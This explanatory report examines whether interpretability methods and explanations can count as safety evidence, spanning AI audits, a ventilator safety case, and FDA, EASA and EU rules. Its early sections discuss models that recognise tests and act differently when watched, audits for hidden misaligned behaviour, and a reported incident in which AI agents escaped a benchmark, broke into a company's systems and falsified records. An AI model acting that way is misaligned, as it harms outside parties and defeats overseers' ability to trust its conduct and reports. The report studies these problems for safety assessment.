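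An assessor needs to know which way those choices went. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the internet forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test recognition's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair. If the model became more careful in 43% of transcripts, the audit makes it look too safe. If it became more reckless because it thought nothing was real, the audit could make it look too dangerous. The suppression experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows how one could begin to measure this effect.

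### Partial translations and missing faults

Much of the early hope of reading a model's internals rested on sparse autoencoders, but their record as evidence is disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple detector trained on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on types of prompt absent from its training data. Detectors based on the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave the method lower priority.

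The result is damaging because the translation apparently lost information the assessor needed. An autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, and whatever it leaves out is missing from the list of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. An assessor can hardly rely on the claim that a model contains no "deception" feature if a second autoencoder might have found one.

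Smith's experiment does not rule out using sparse autoencoders to suggest what to look for in a model. Although someone who already knows the concept can train a direct detector for it, the Marks audit began without a known concept. However, AuditBench also tested discovery, and the autoencoders barely helped.

Other tools also have gaps. The Jacobian lens, for example, translates the activity in a model's middle layers into words the model is likely to produce. It relies on an average over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt this average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It recovers intermediate concepts more reliably, but they call the work preliminary.

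These gaps matter most when an assessor wants to show that a model lacks some behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. That figure is optimistic, because the AuditBench agent knew there was something to find. Repeat audits would lower the chance by less than the first did, because a behaviour that one audit misses is likely to be hard for the next to find. A mathematical proof could rule a behaviour out, but compact proofs have so far worked only on very small networks.

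Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to exist throughout the company's models without its knowledge. The report doesn't rely on inspection alone for this claim. It also draws on the company's experience with earlier models, details of the training process, and its assessment of the finished models. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

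### A tool whose makers have lowered their aims

Researchers who specialise in these methods have become less ambitious about them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where it can measure progress. The team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). These behaviours involve large models, complex environments and agents that reason at length, and testing is also weakest under these conditions.

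Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how a network's parts produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Lindsey argues that this work is urgent because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as more of a model's thinking happens internally.

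This is a good reason to invest in reading activations, but it doesn't show that the evidence available now is reliable. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, AISI accepts that oversight largely works today but expects its foundations to erode. Future models may, for example, lack internal representations that people can interpret. AISI also judges that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. Barez and colleagues support using mechanistic methods together with behavioural ones, but warn that partial understanding can produce false confidence.

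For now, internal evidence is most convincing when it answers a narrow question and somebody checks the answer by intervening on the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. That requires access to the model, which outside investigators may not get. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating on site. By Henry's account, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could have looked for a direction inside the model and changed it.

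## How are explanations used in a safety case?

An assessor who has collected test results, explanations, proofs and trials with clinicians still has to decide whether they show that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers write down that reasoning in a safety case so that others can check it. Dong and colleagues note that British regulation makes safety cases mandatory in the nuclear industry.

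The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the extubation network meets its safety requirement", and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the evidence is good performance on 231 past admissions, and the claim is that the network will perform well next year. The argument then needs the premise that next year's patients will resemble those in the test. A reviewer can accept all the test results and still reject that premise. The paper sorts evidence into seven families, one of which is evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. The other six include empirical results, formal methods, expert judgement and data from operation.

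The top claim usually requires all the claims below it to be true. If there are four and the assessor is 95% confident in each, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 80%, because the doubts can add up. If one of the four has no evidence, excellent explanations supporting another can't make up for it.

### The ventilator network, claim by claim

Jia and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for the extubation network. The top claim is that the network meets its requirement for timely predictions. They divide this claim by stage of development (data, choice of algorithm, training, and verification and validation) and divide the last stage further.

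| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None in this case study | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUC of six types of model | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Partly supported |
| The software is correct and gives repeatable results | None in this case study | Undeveloped |
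| The network performs well | AUC | Supported |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | Feature ranking, medical literature, clinicians' opinions | Supported |

Explanations are evidence for three of these claims. The claim about the choice of algorithm mentions explainability, but its evidence is a comparison of performance. The network had an AUC of 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. Jia and colleagues write that logistic regression would have been the right choice if readability had mattered more.

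This result counts against Rudin's expectation that readable models can match opaque ones on data of this kind, but it isn't conclusive. The random forest scored only 0.748, less than the single decision tree. Combining many trees usually improves on one, so the alternatives may have been poorly tuned. The comparison also omits additive models, the readable type that did well on the pneumonia data. And AUC measures only how well the network ranks patients, not how often it is wrong at the 0.5 threshold or whether its recommendations are timely.

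**Influential examples.** Some patients need their breathing tube put back within 48 hours of its removal. Removing it too early is one possible cause, so a network trained on these re-intubated patients might learn to recommend extubation too soon. Jia and colleagues trained one network with them and one without, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient for whom the two networks disagreed. Only the network trained without re-intubated patients correctly recommended continuing ventilation. Influence functions identified the 15 training cases that had made the other network's prediction worse, and three of them were re-intubated patients. Among the most influential re-intubated patients, more had a harmful effect than a helpful one, so Jia and colleagues left the whole group out of training.

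This supports the claim that training reflected the safety requirement, because it connects a dangerous kind of error to a particular group of patients. But for other patients, the network trained on everyone may have been the one that was right. Three out of 15 is also hard to interpret without knowing how common re-intubation was. If a fifth of the training patients had been re-intubated, we would expect three among any 15 chosen at random.

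A more direct test, which needs no explanation method, would be to count how often each network recommends extubation too early across all held-out patients on whom the networks disagree. Influence functions would be more valuable if nobody already suspected the re-intubated patients, because developers could start from a wrong prediction and look for what the harmful training cases have in common. Jia and colleagues also suggest this use.

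DeepLIFT ranked sedation and the oxygen setting as the two most important features, followed by the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues compared the top five with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, consulted clinicians, and found that the ranking agreed well with medical knowledge. For example, the checklist requires patients to be "cooperative and pain free", which corresponds to light sedation.

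If the ranking describes the network faithfully, it supports the claim that the network relies on clinically valid factors. But there is no sign that the clinicians wrote down what they expected before they saw the ranking, and this affects how strongly their agreement supports the claim. Suppose they would have accepted any of 20 of the 25 inputs as a sensible member of the top five. A random ranking would satisfy them 29% of the time. If they had named ten acceptable inputs in advance, a random ranking would satisfy them only about 0.5% of the time.

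The scores are also averages over the whole dataset, so they could hide a small group of patients for whom the network relies heavily on age. A medically sensible input can also be a shortcut. Clinicians choose the ventilator's mode, and they may switch it after deciding to take a patient off the machine. A network could then predict their decision from the mode without assessing the patient. It would do well on past records, and the mode's high rank would seem medically reasonable. Testers could check for this by measuring performance separately on patients whose mode had not yet changed.

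Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals, or altered records, for the 78-year-old woman whose original score was 0.93. All three halve one pressure setting, add a successfully completed breathing trial and change the ventilator's mode. Two contain two further changes each and score 0.44 and 0.36. The third contains six further changes and scores 0.17. Since reversing the prediction took at least five changes in every case, Jia and colleagues conclude that the network is robust for this patient. They add that one patient can't establish robustness in general, and that developers should repeat the exercise for many more.

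Even for this patient, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method found three ways to reverse the output but did not prove that fewer changes would not be enough. In the record that scores 0.36, the two further changes are tiny: oxygen saturation falls from 98 to 96, and the volume of a breath rises from 541 to 560. The three shared changes might well be enough alone, and developers could check by running the network on one more record. To prove that five is the minimum, a verifier would have to show that no change to any of the 12,650 groups of four inputs can reverse the output.

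Using these changes to measure robustness is also a problem. A robust network keeps its output when an irrelevant detail changes, but a completed breathing trial and a lower pressure setting are signs of recovery, so perhaps the output should change. A network that did not use these signs would need more changes to reverse its output, so it would look more robust.

The counterfactuals are more useful as questions for clinicians. In two of them, the patient is still on pure oxygen when the network recommends removing the tube. The checklist treats the oxygen setting as a criterion for readiness, so a clinician might well call this a dangerous error. But the same two records combine a completed spontaneous breathing trial with a spontaneous breathing rate of zero, which suggests that real patients may never have such records. Testers could check whether the problem occurs in practice by looking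 for real patients on high oxygen for whom the network recommends removing the tube.

### Why Jia and colleagues call explanation insufficient

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. They accept Rudin's point that post-hoc explanations can't match the model completely, and they leave it to clinical judgement to justify what the model relies on. Developers also have no agreed way to choose between explanation methods, because the methods that score best depend on how a study measures quality.

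For these reasons, they write that their evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Their safety case has the advantage of showing how much is missing, because Goal Structuring Notation marks each unfinished claim with a diamond. A reviewer can see at once that nobody has yet argued for the quality of the data. A report that presented only the ranking and the counterfactuals could easily leave a reader more confident than the evidence allows.

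### A reusable argument about interpretability

Safety engineers often reuse the structure of an argument, which they call a pattern, and fill in the details for each new system. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide one for the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Habli later worked on the ventilator safety case as well. To support the claim, a developer has to argue for three things:

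- **Method.** The explanation is of the type that the claim requires, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- **Context.** The right people receive it at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Format.** Those people can understand it in the form in which they receive it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system from Google DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network converts a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently to refer the patient. Eye specialists reason in the same two steps, so Ward and Habli argue that the system's overall logic is transparent to these specialists, even though nobody has explained either network. They consider the faithfulness claim easy to support because the map is a real step in the computation.

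The tissue map is more useful than a heatmap, which may not reflect how a network reached its output. A specialist can compare the tissue map with the scan and catch an error in the first network. But the map doesn't show how the second network gets from the tissues to the diagnosis. If the second network has learned a shortcut, it could give a wrong diagnosis even from a perfect map.

The pattern also makes a weakness in the ventilator safety case easier to see. Jia and colleagues justify their choice of DeepLIFT by noting that it copes with abrupt jumps in the gradient and can still assign scores where the gradient is zero. These are good reasons to prefer it to the plain gradient, but they don't show that its scores are right for this network. Under Ward and Habli's pattern, the developer would have to provide separate evidence that the scores are faithful to the network.

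A system could satisfy the whole pattern and still be unsafe, because specialists may understand exactly how it makes its mistakes. Ward and Habli intend the pattern as one part of a wider safety case. They took their example from a published paper and left testing the pattern with practitioners to future work.

### A proposal for the NHS

Two clinical safety standards apply to software in England's National Health Service (NHS), DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety case, monitoring after release, and a hazard log of what could go wrong and the steps taken to reduce the risk. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) argues that the standards assume software that behaves predictably and don't specify how to document an AI system's reasoning. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the paper's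 proposal is not NHS policy.

The framework adds explanations to existing documents at five points. Global explanations go into the hazard log, and local ones support validation. Clinicians review explanations during clinical evaluation, the safety case links them to the remaining risks, and staff monitor them for changes after release. Gigiu also recommends labelling each explanation with the exact versions of the model and data that produced it. Otherwise, a safety case could easily contain a ranking from a network that the developer has since retrained.

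Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis warning system. SHAP scores showed that the model gave a lot of weight to age and white blood cell count, and little to breathing rate and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). The safety team recorded the hazard that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the developers added data and retrained the model, the SHAP scores were better balanced, and this change went into the safety case as evidence for validation.

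The explanation is useful in the first half of this example because it gives the team a specific danger to investigate. The second half is less convincing because balanced SHAP scores don't show that the team has dealt with the hazard. The hazard was that the model would miss patients, so the evidence should be that the retrained model misses fewer of them. If balance becomes the target, developers may also keep retraining until the chart looks right, regardless of whether the model still misses patients with unusual symptoms.

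Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and says they should complement performance testing, not replace it, but also calls them core safety evidence in the same paper. The more cautious description fits the example better, because nobody had tested the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it.

### Explanations on a real product

Neither proposal included a test on a deployed product. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has come closer, in a sandbox where companies try out products under its supervision. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes trials of OncoFlow, a tool that prepares breast cancer cases for the meetings where specialists decide on treatment. One part of the tool extracts facts from medical reports, and another finds the treatment guidelines that apply. The company used 12,000 anonymised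 reports from a London hospital trust and simulated the conditions of a real meeting.

The best version extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy. According to SHAP, the spread of the cancer to distant organs and the tumour's HER2 status (whether it has high levels of the HER2 protein) influenced the output most. Of 16 clinicians surveyed, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and 15 valued knowing how much weight it gave to each clinical feature.

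These answers show that clinicians want explanations, which is relevant to Ward and Habli's requirements for context and format. They don't show that the SHAP scores were correct, or that seeing them helped anyone notice the extraction errors. OncoFlow's links to guidelines may be more useful for catching errors. The tool quotes the passages it bases a suggestion on, so a specialist can check whether they apply to the patient without knowing how the model chose them.

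### Can anyone show that an explanation is correct?

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, a working group that included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways, thought that a precise and correct explanation could give a certification authority confidence in a model. However, they found no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct. They also left open how much explanation certification needs and how to measure confidence in an explanation. Their work covered models that finish learning before use, which are the easiest case.

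Some researchers suggested building a causal model of how the network works, but acknowledged that a complete enough model could replace the network. Rudin makes a similar argument about surrogates.

Later research has filled part of the gap. Formal explanations and compact proofs provide guarantees, but only in limited cases. Experiments with planted faults measure how often a method finds a known problem.

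None of this establishes that an averaged DeepLIFT ranking is correct for the extubation network. Gigiu proposes that developers report how stable their explanations are, but a stable explanation can be consistently wrong. *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions* (Adejumobi and Adeniya, 2026) reports that the relationship between stability and reliability depends on the model's architecture, and that stable explanations alone do not justify trust. Participants at a workshop run by the UK regulator, the MHRA, heard the more basic objection that explanation methods often add another layer to interpret without really showing how the model works (*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*).

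Developers can often avoid the problem by replacing a vague claim with one that they can check. The claim "The network relies on clinically valid factors" depends on a ranking that nobody can confirm. A narrower claim is "Changing a patient's recorded gender or ethnicity never changes the recommendation", which testers can check on every held-out record by entering each possible value. They would need a proof to show that it holds for all possible records. Developers can still use the ranking to choose which narrower claims to check.

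*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) makes a similar distinction between types of evidence. Testers can measure a system's failure rate directly. Heatmaps and other ways of looking inside a model may not measure anything that leads to failures, so Burton uses them to complement other analyses, for example to investigate why a model failed on certain inputs. The table below applies this distinction to individual claims. Direct evidence can establish a claim by itself, while supporting evidence makes it more credible or suggests what to test.

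| Claim | Explanation as evidence | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| These three readings guarantee this output | Direct, if a verifier has proved it | Nothing for this version of the network |
| This decision tree never uses the patient's age | Direct, because people can read the tree | A check that the product uses this tree |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | Supporting | Tests that change those factors and suspected shortcuts |
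| The training data suit the purpose | Supporting | Checks of the records and of who is missing from them |
| Irrelevant changes don't reverse the output | Supporting (though one realistic counterexample disproves the claim) | Tests on many patients, or a proof |
| The network fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | None | Random tests from the operational profile |
| Clinicians catch the network's errors | None | Trials with clinicians and planted errors |
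| A guard blocks every dangerous output | None, if the explanation covers only the network | Tests or a proof of the guard |
| Patients do better when staff use the network | None | A clinical trial |

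## What do regulators ask for?

Jia and colleagues could leave parts of their safety case undeveloped because they were not seeking approval for the extubation network. A manufacturer who wants to sell it has to satisfy a regulator, who decides which evidence counts. The regulator could require explanations, or accept them in place of some tests. The table compares how regulators in medicine, aviation and banking handled both options as of December 2026.

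| Text | Legal status | Must anyone get an explanation? | Can an explanation reduce testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change control plans (2025) | Recommendations | No | No |
| FDA discussion paper on generative devices (2026) | Request for comments | No | Possibly, if users can check the outputs |
| US exclusion for clinical decision support software | Statute | Yes, the clinician | Yes, because the software needs no FDA authorisation |
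| EASA concept paper and proposal NPA 2025-07 | Preliminary guidance and a proposed rule | Yes: engineers, investigators and operators | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, but duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028 | Yes: users and some affected people | No |
| US guidance on model risk in banks (2026) | Recommendations | Yes, in effect: reviewers have to understand the model's design | No |

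### Permission to change a medical device

The extubation network's manufacturer will want to retrain it as new patient records arrive. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer ask at the start for permission to make a series of changes.

The FDA accepted the first such plans around 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave it explicit authority for them in 2022. The FDA's August 2025 guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose a different approach. The plan itself has more force than the guidance because the FDA reviews it as part of the application, and the manufacturer can then make changes without a new application only if the plan describes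 them.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the manufacturer's intended changes, such as retraining the extubation network every six months on recent patients. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain the network, test the new version and release it, and what scores the new version must reach. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, training on patients from one hospital might make the network less accurate at others.

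One of the FDA's examples is software that watches hospital patients' vital signs and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If a retrained version meets the targets in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer has to submit a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan doesn't cover it.

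The plan does not have to explain how the new version reaches its outputs. The manufacturer avoids filing another application, but still has to run all the tests in the protocol on each new version. An explanation could support the impact assessment, though the new version would still have to pass the tests. For example, the developer of the hypothetical decision tree could show exactly which patients a lower oxygen threshold affects.

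Pass marks set relative to the previous version can let small losses add up. If the protocol allows each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85% over ten updates without a failed test. Holding every version to the original targets, as Fibresolve's plan did, prevents this. A manufacturer might also keep retraining until a version passes by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, a manufacturer who tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

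These plans can in principle cover devices that keep learning in use, but as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any such device, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

### An exam for generative devices

Regulators usually ask for tests on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 concerns generative devices, for which tests are hard even to design. The FDA writes that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026), and that evaluating every conceivable input may be unreasonable. *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) compares this with medical school, where nobody tests students on every situation they might face in their careers.

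The paper has no legal force. The FDA says that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later, so formal policy on generative devices may also be years away.

The FDA has not yet authorised any device with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, mentions UpDoc as a possible exception. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to talk to patients, but the conversation is built around a deterministic protocol. People can read such a protocol, so the case doesn't show how the FDA would treat a device whose language model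 makes the medical decisions itself.

The FDA suggests grading a device's risk by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and by how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Riskier devices would need more evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives two examples from the FDA's paper. A device that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

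That evidence would come from a procedure modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first put the finished device through benchmarks, and would have to test the device as hospitals will use it, not the underlying language model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover:

- Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the approved purpose, and expressing uncertainty where the medical evidence is disputed. A device fails if it refuses too many proper requests, as well as if users can talk it into improper ones.
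- Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation (such as adjusting a dose for a patient's weight) and communication.
- Two concern generalisation. Testers repeat and rephrase questions, change the order of the information and hold long conversations, and they compare results across groups of patients.
- One concerns agents, which would have to plan safely, notice when a tool has failed and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

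The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. The options range from running the device on old patient records, through shadow deployment, to a randomised trial. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working hospital but staff don't see its outputs. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. Where people and the device will work together, the comparison might use their joint performance.

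*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz also finds a gap at the start of the process. Acceptance criteria should come from the designers' requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The extubation network had this problem with its requirement for "timely" predictions. An exam doesn't solve this problem, because the examiners still have to decide what a good answer is.

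### What the FDA leaves to explanation

Explanation has almost no role in this scheme. None of the ten elements covers whether the device can show how it reached an answer. Expressing uncertainty and communicating clearly come closest, and testers can judge both from the outputs alone. The FDA cites two studies that call generative AI too "opaque" for current device regulation and propose exams and supervised practice as the remedy.

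FDA advisers and scientists have also focused on judging outputs. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health wanted manufacturers to report how repeatable a device's outputs are, how often it makes errors or invents facts, how severe the errors are and how it performs under stress tests. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025), whose corresponding author works at the FDA, divides evaluation methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by other models.

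The FDA wants to know more about how companies build their models. Many device manufacturers will rely on another company's language model, which they can't inspect. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with it in confidence, including the model's architecture, the origin of the training data and known failures in healthcare, along with a commitment to give notice of updates. This information could help reviewers choose tests, but it does not explain any particular output. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little reason to volunteer it.

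An explanation might matter indirectly, by helping users check a device's output. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering a higher risk rating for laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing, because users often can't verify the basis for the output. It may treat devices for patients as riskier for a similar reason. If a higher rating requires more evidence, a manufacturer who helps users check the output might need to provide less. The FDA has not said whether it would accept this, or how a manufacturer could show that users actually check the output.

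American law already goes further for one type of software. Since 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions has not legally counted as a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, and that the discussion paper borrows some of its ideas without changing it.

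Software that meets the conditions needs no authorisation, so its developer does not have to show the FDA test results. In this case, the regulator accepts an explanation in place of testing. The rationale is that clinicians will catch the software's errors, but in experiments they often missed errors even when they saw explanations.

The exclusion makes most sense for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, because a doctor can check whether the recommendation follows from the guideline. The extubation network has no such source, and a ranking of its inputs would not show the doctor whether it had weighed them correctly for this patient. The doctor would also need to know how often the network is right. In the 2022 version of its guidance on the exclusion, the FDA recommended that developers describe validation results along with the software's logic and data, so test results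 were part of the "basis" that clinicians should review.

### Selling first and checking later

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This is the most contested idea in the discussion paper. Manufacturers would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for a decline in performance. These later tests, rather than an explanation, would allow less testing before approval.

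The risk to patients depends on what share of conversations the clinicians review. Suppose they read a random 1% and recognise every failure. By the zero-failure bound, they need to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. By then the device will have had 300,000 conversations, about 300 of them faulty. If failures are ten times rarer, the review takes ten times longer, but about 300 patients still receive a faulty answer first. Reviewing 10% of conversations would reduce this to about 30.

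The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics strongly supports moving evidence collection to after release. It argues that a study before approval measures one version in one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this kind of bargain in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

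Business groups object to the comparison with doctors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to drop general "competency" and instead test whether a device performs particular tasks safely under its intended conditions. The objection is sound, though limited. A doctor who passes an exam has shown other abilities in the process, and examiners know from long experience what a pass predicts. Nobody has that experience with language models, which may answer an exam question correctly and fail on a slightly different one.

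Groups representing hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. They want developers to be responsible for a device's safety and performance because they believe developers are best placed to evaluate it, as Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for decision support, which relies on the clinician to check the software's reasons.

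### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, gives explanation a much more definite role. It devotes two chapters to it in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 283-page concept paper. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. EASA has left the more independent Level 3 systems for later. Companies can use the paper to prepare for an approval, but EASA doesn't yet consider it definitive guidance.

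One chapter covers explanations for people who develop, certify or investigate a system, and is part of AI assurance. The other covers explanations during operation, and is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. One of EASA's case studies, a system that uses cameras to guide an aircraft to the runway, can illustrate the difference. Before approval, an engineer may want to know whether the network finds the runway by its markings or by a building next to it in the training pictures. After an accident, an investigator needs a record of the camera images and the network's output. A pilot about to land has no time for either, but needs to know at once if the output is uncertain or if the weather is outside the system's approved limits.

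EASA therefore uses "explainability" more broadly than most researchers do. A warning that fog has exceeded the approved limits is useful to the pilot even though it doesn't explain how the network works. Engineers can also test the warning directly by showing the system foggy pictures and counting how often it appears.

Behavioural evidence comes mainly from what EASA calls learning assurance. It replaces the traditional practice of tracing each requirement to a line of code. For the landing system, the process would run roughly as follows:

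1. Engineers define where the system may operate, including the types of runway, heights, light and weather.
2. They collect pictures, check the labels and show that the pictures cover all of these conditions.
3. They train the network, record their choices and fix its parameters.
4. They measure its accuracy on pictures that they kept apart from training, and check that small disturbances don't change its output much.
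5. They install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because converting a network to run on different hardware can alter its outputs.
6. They check independently that the data and tests cover all the requirements.

A good explanation doesn't excuse the applicant from any of these steps or reduce the testing required. But if engineers can't understand the network well enough, EASA expects them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways, such as adding an independent monitor or a conventional backup.

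EASA began turning these ideas into rules with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment until February 2026. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft through aviation law rather than directly. The proposal contains general requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA completes this process.

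EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, for now, certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers must retrain them offline and release each new version through a controlled, documented process, while operators monitor performance in service. EASA would also initially limit how critical AI's functions can be. The adaptive controller on the Cessna would not qualify, even with a complete explanation of what it had learned on each flight.

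The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule on explanation. It told Halldale that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks, including the one in the landing system. EASA's approach allows for a network that engineers only partly understand, provided they test it thoroughly and limit the harm it can do.

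### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers many fields, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include most AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and systems used to assess people's creditworthiness. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

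Article 13, the main rule on transparency, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may be unsafe. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act doesn't prescribe a method of explanation or specify how faithful an explanation has to be. A hospital might be able to interpret the extubation network's score using only a table showing how often patients with each score needed the tube put back in.

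Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is sensible given the experiments with clinicians. However, a manufacturer could satisfy the wording by adding a heatmap and a warning, without measuring whether people then overrule wrong outputs more often.

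Under Article 15, the system must also be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. Article 9 requires developers to test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. These duties apply in addition to those on transparency, and the Act has no provision for trading one for the other. A bank must test a perfectly readable credit model just as it must test a neural network.

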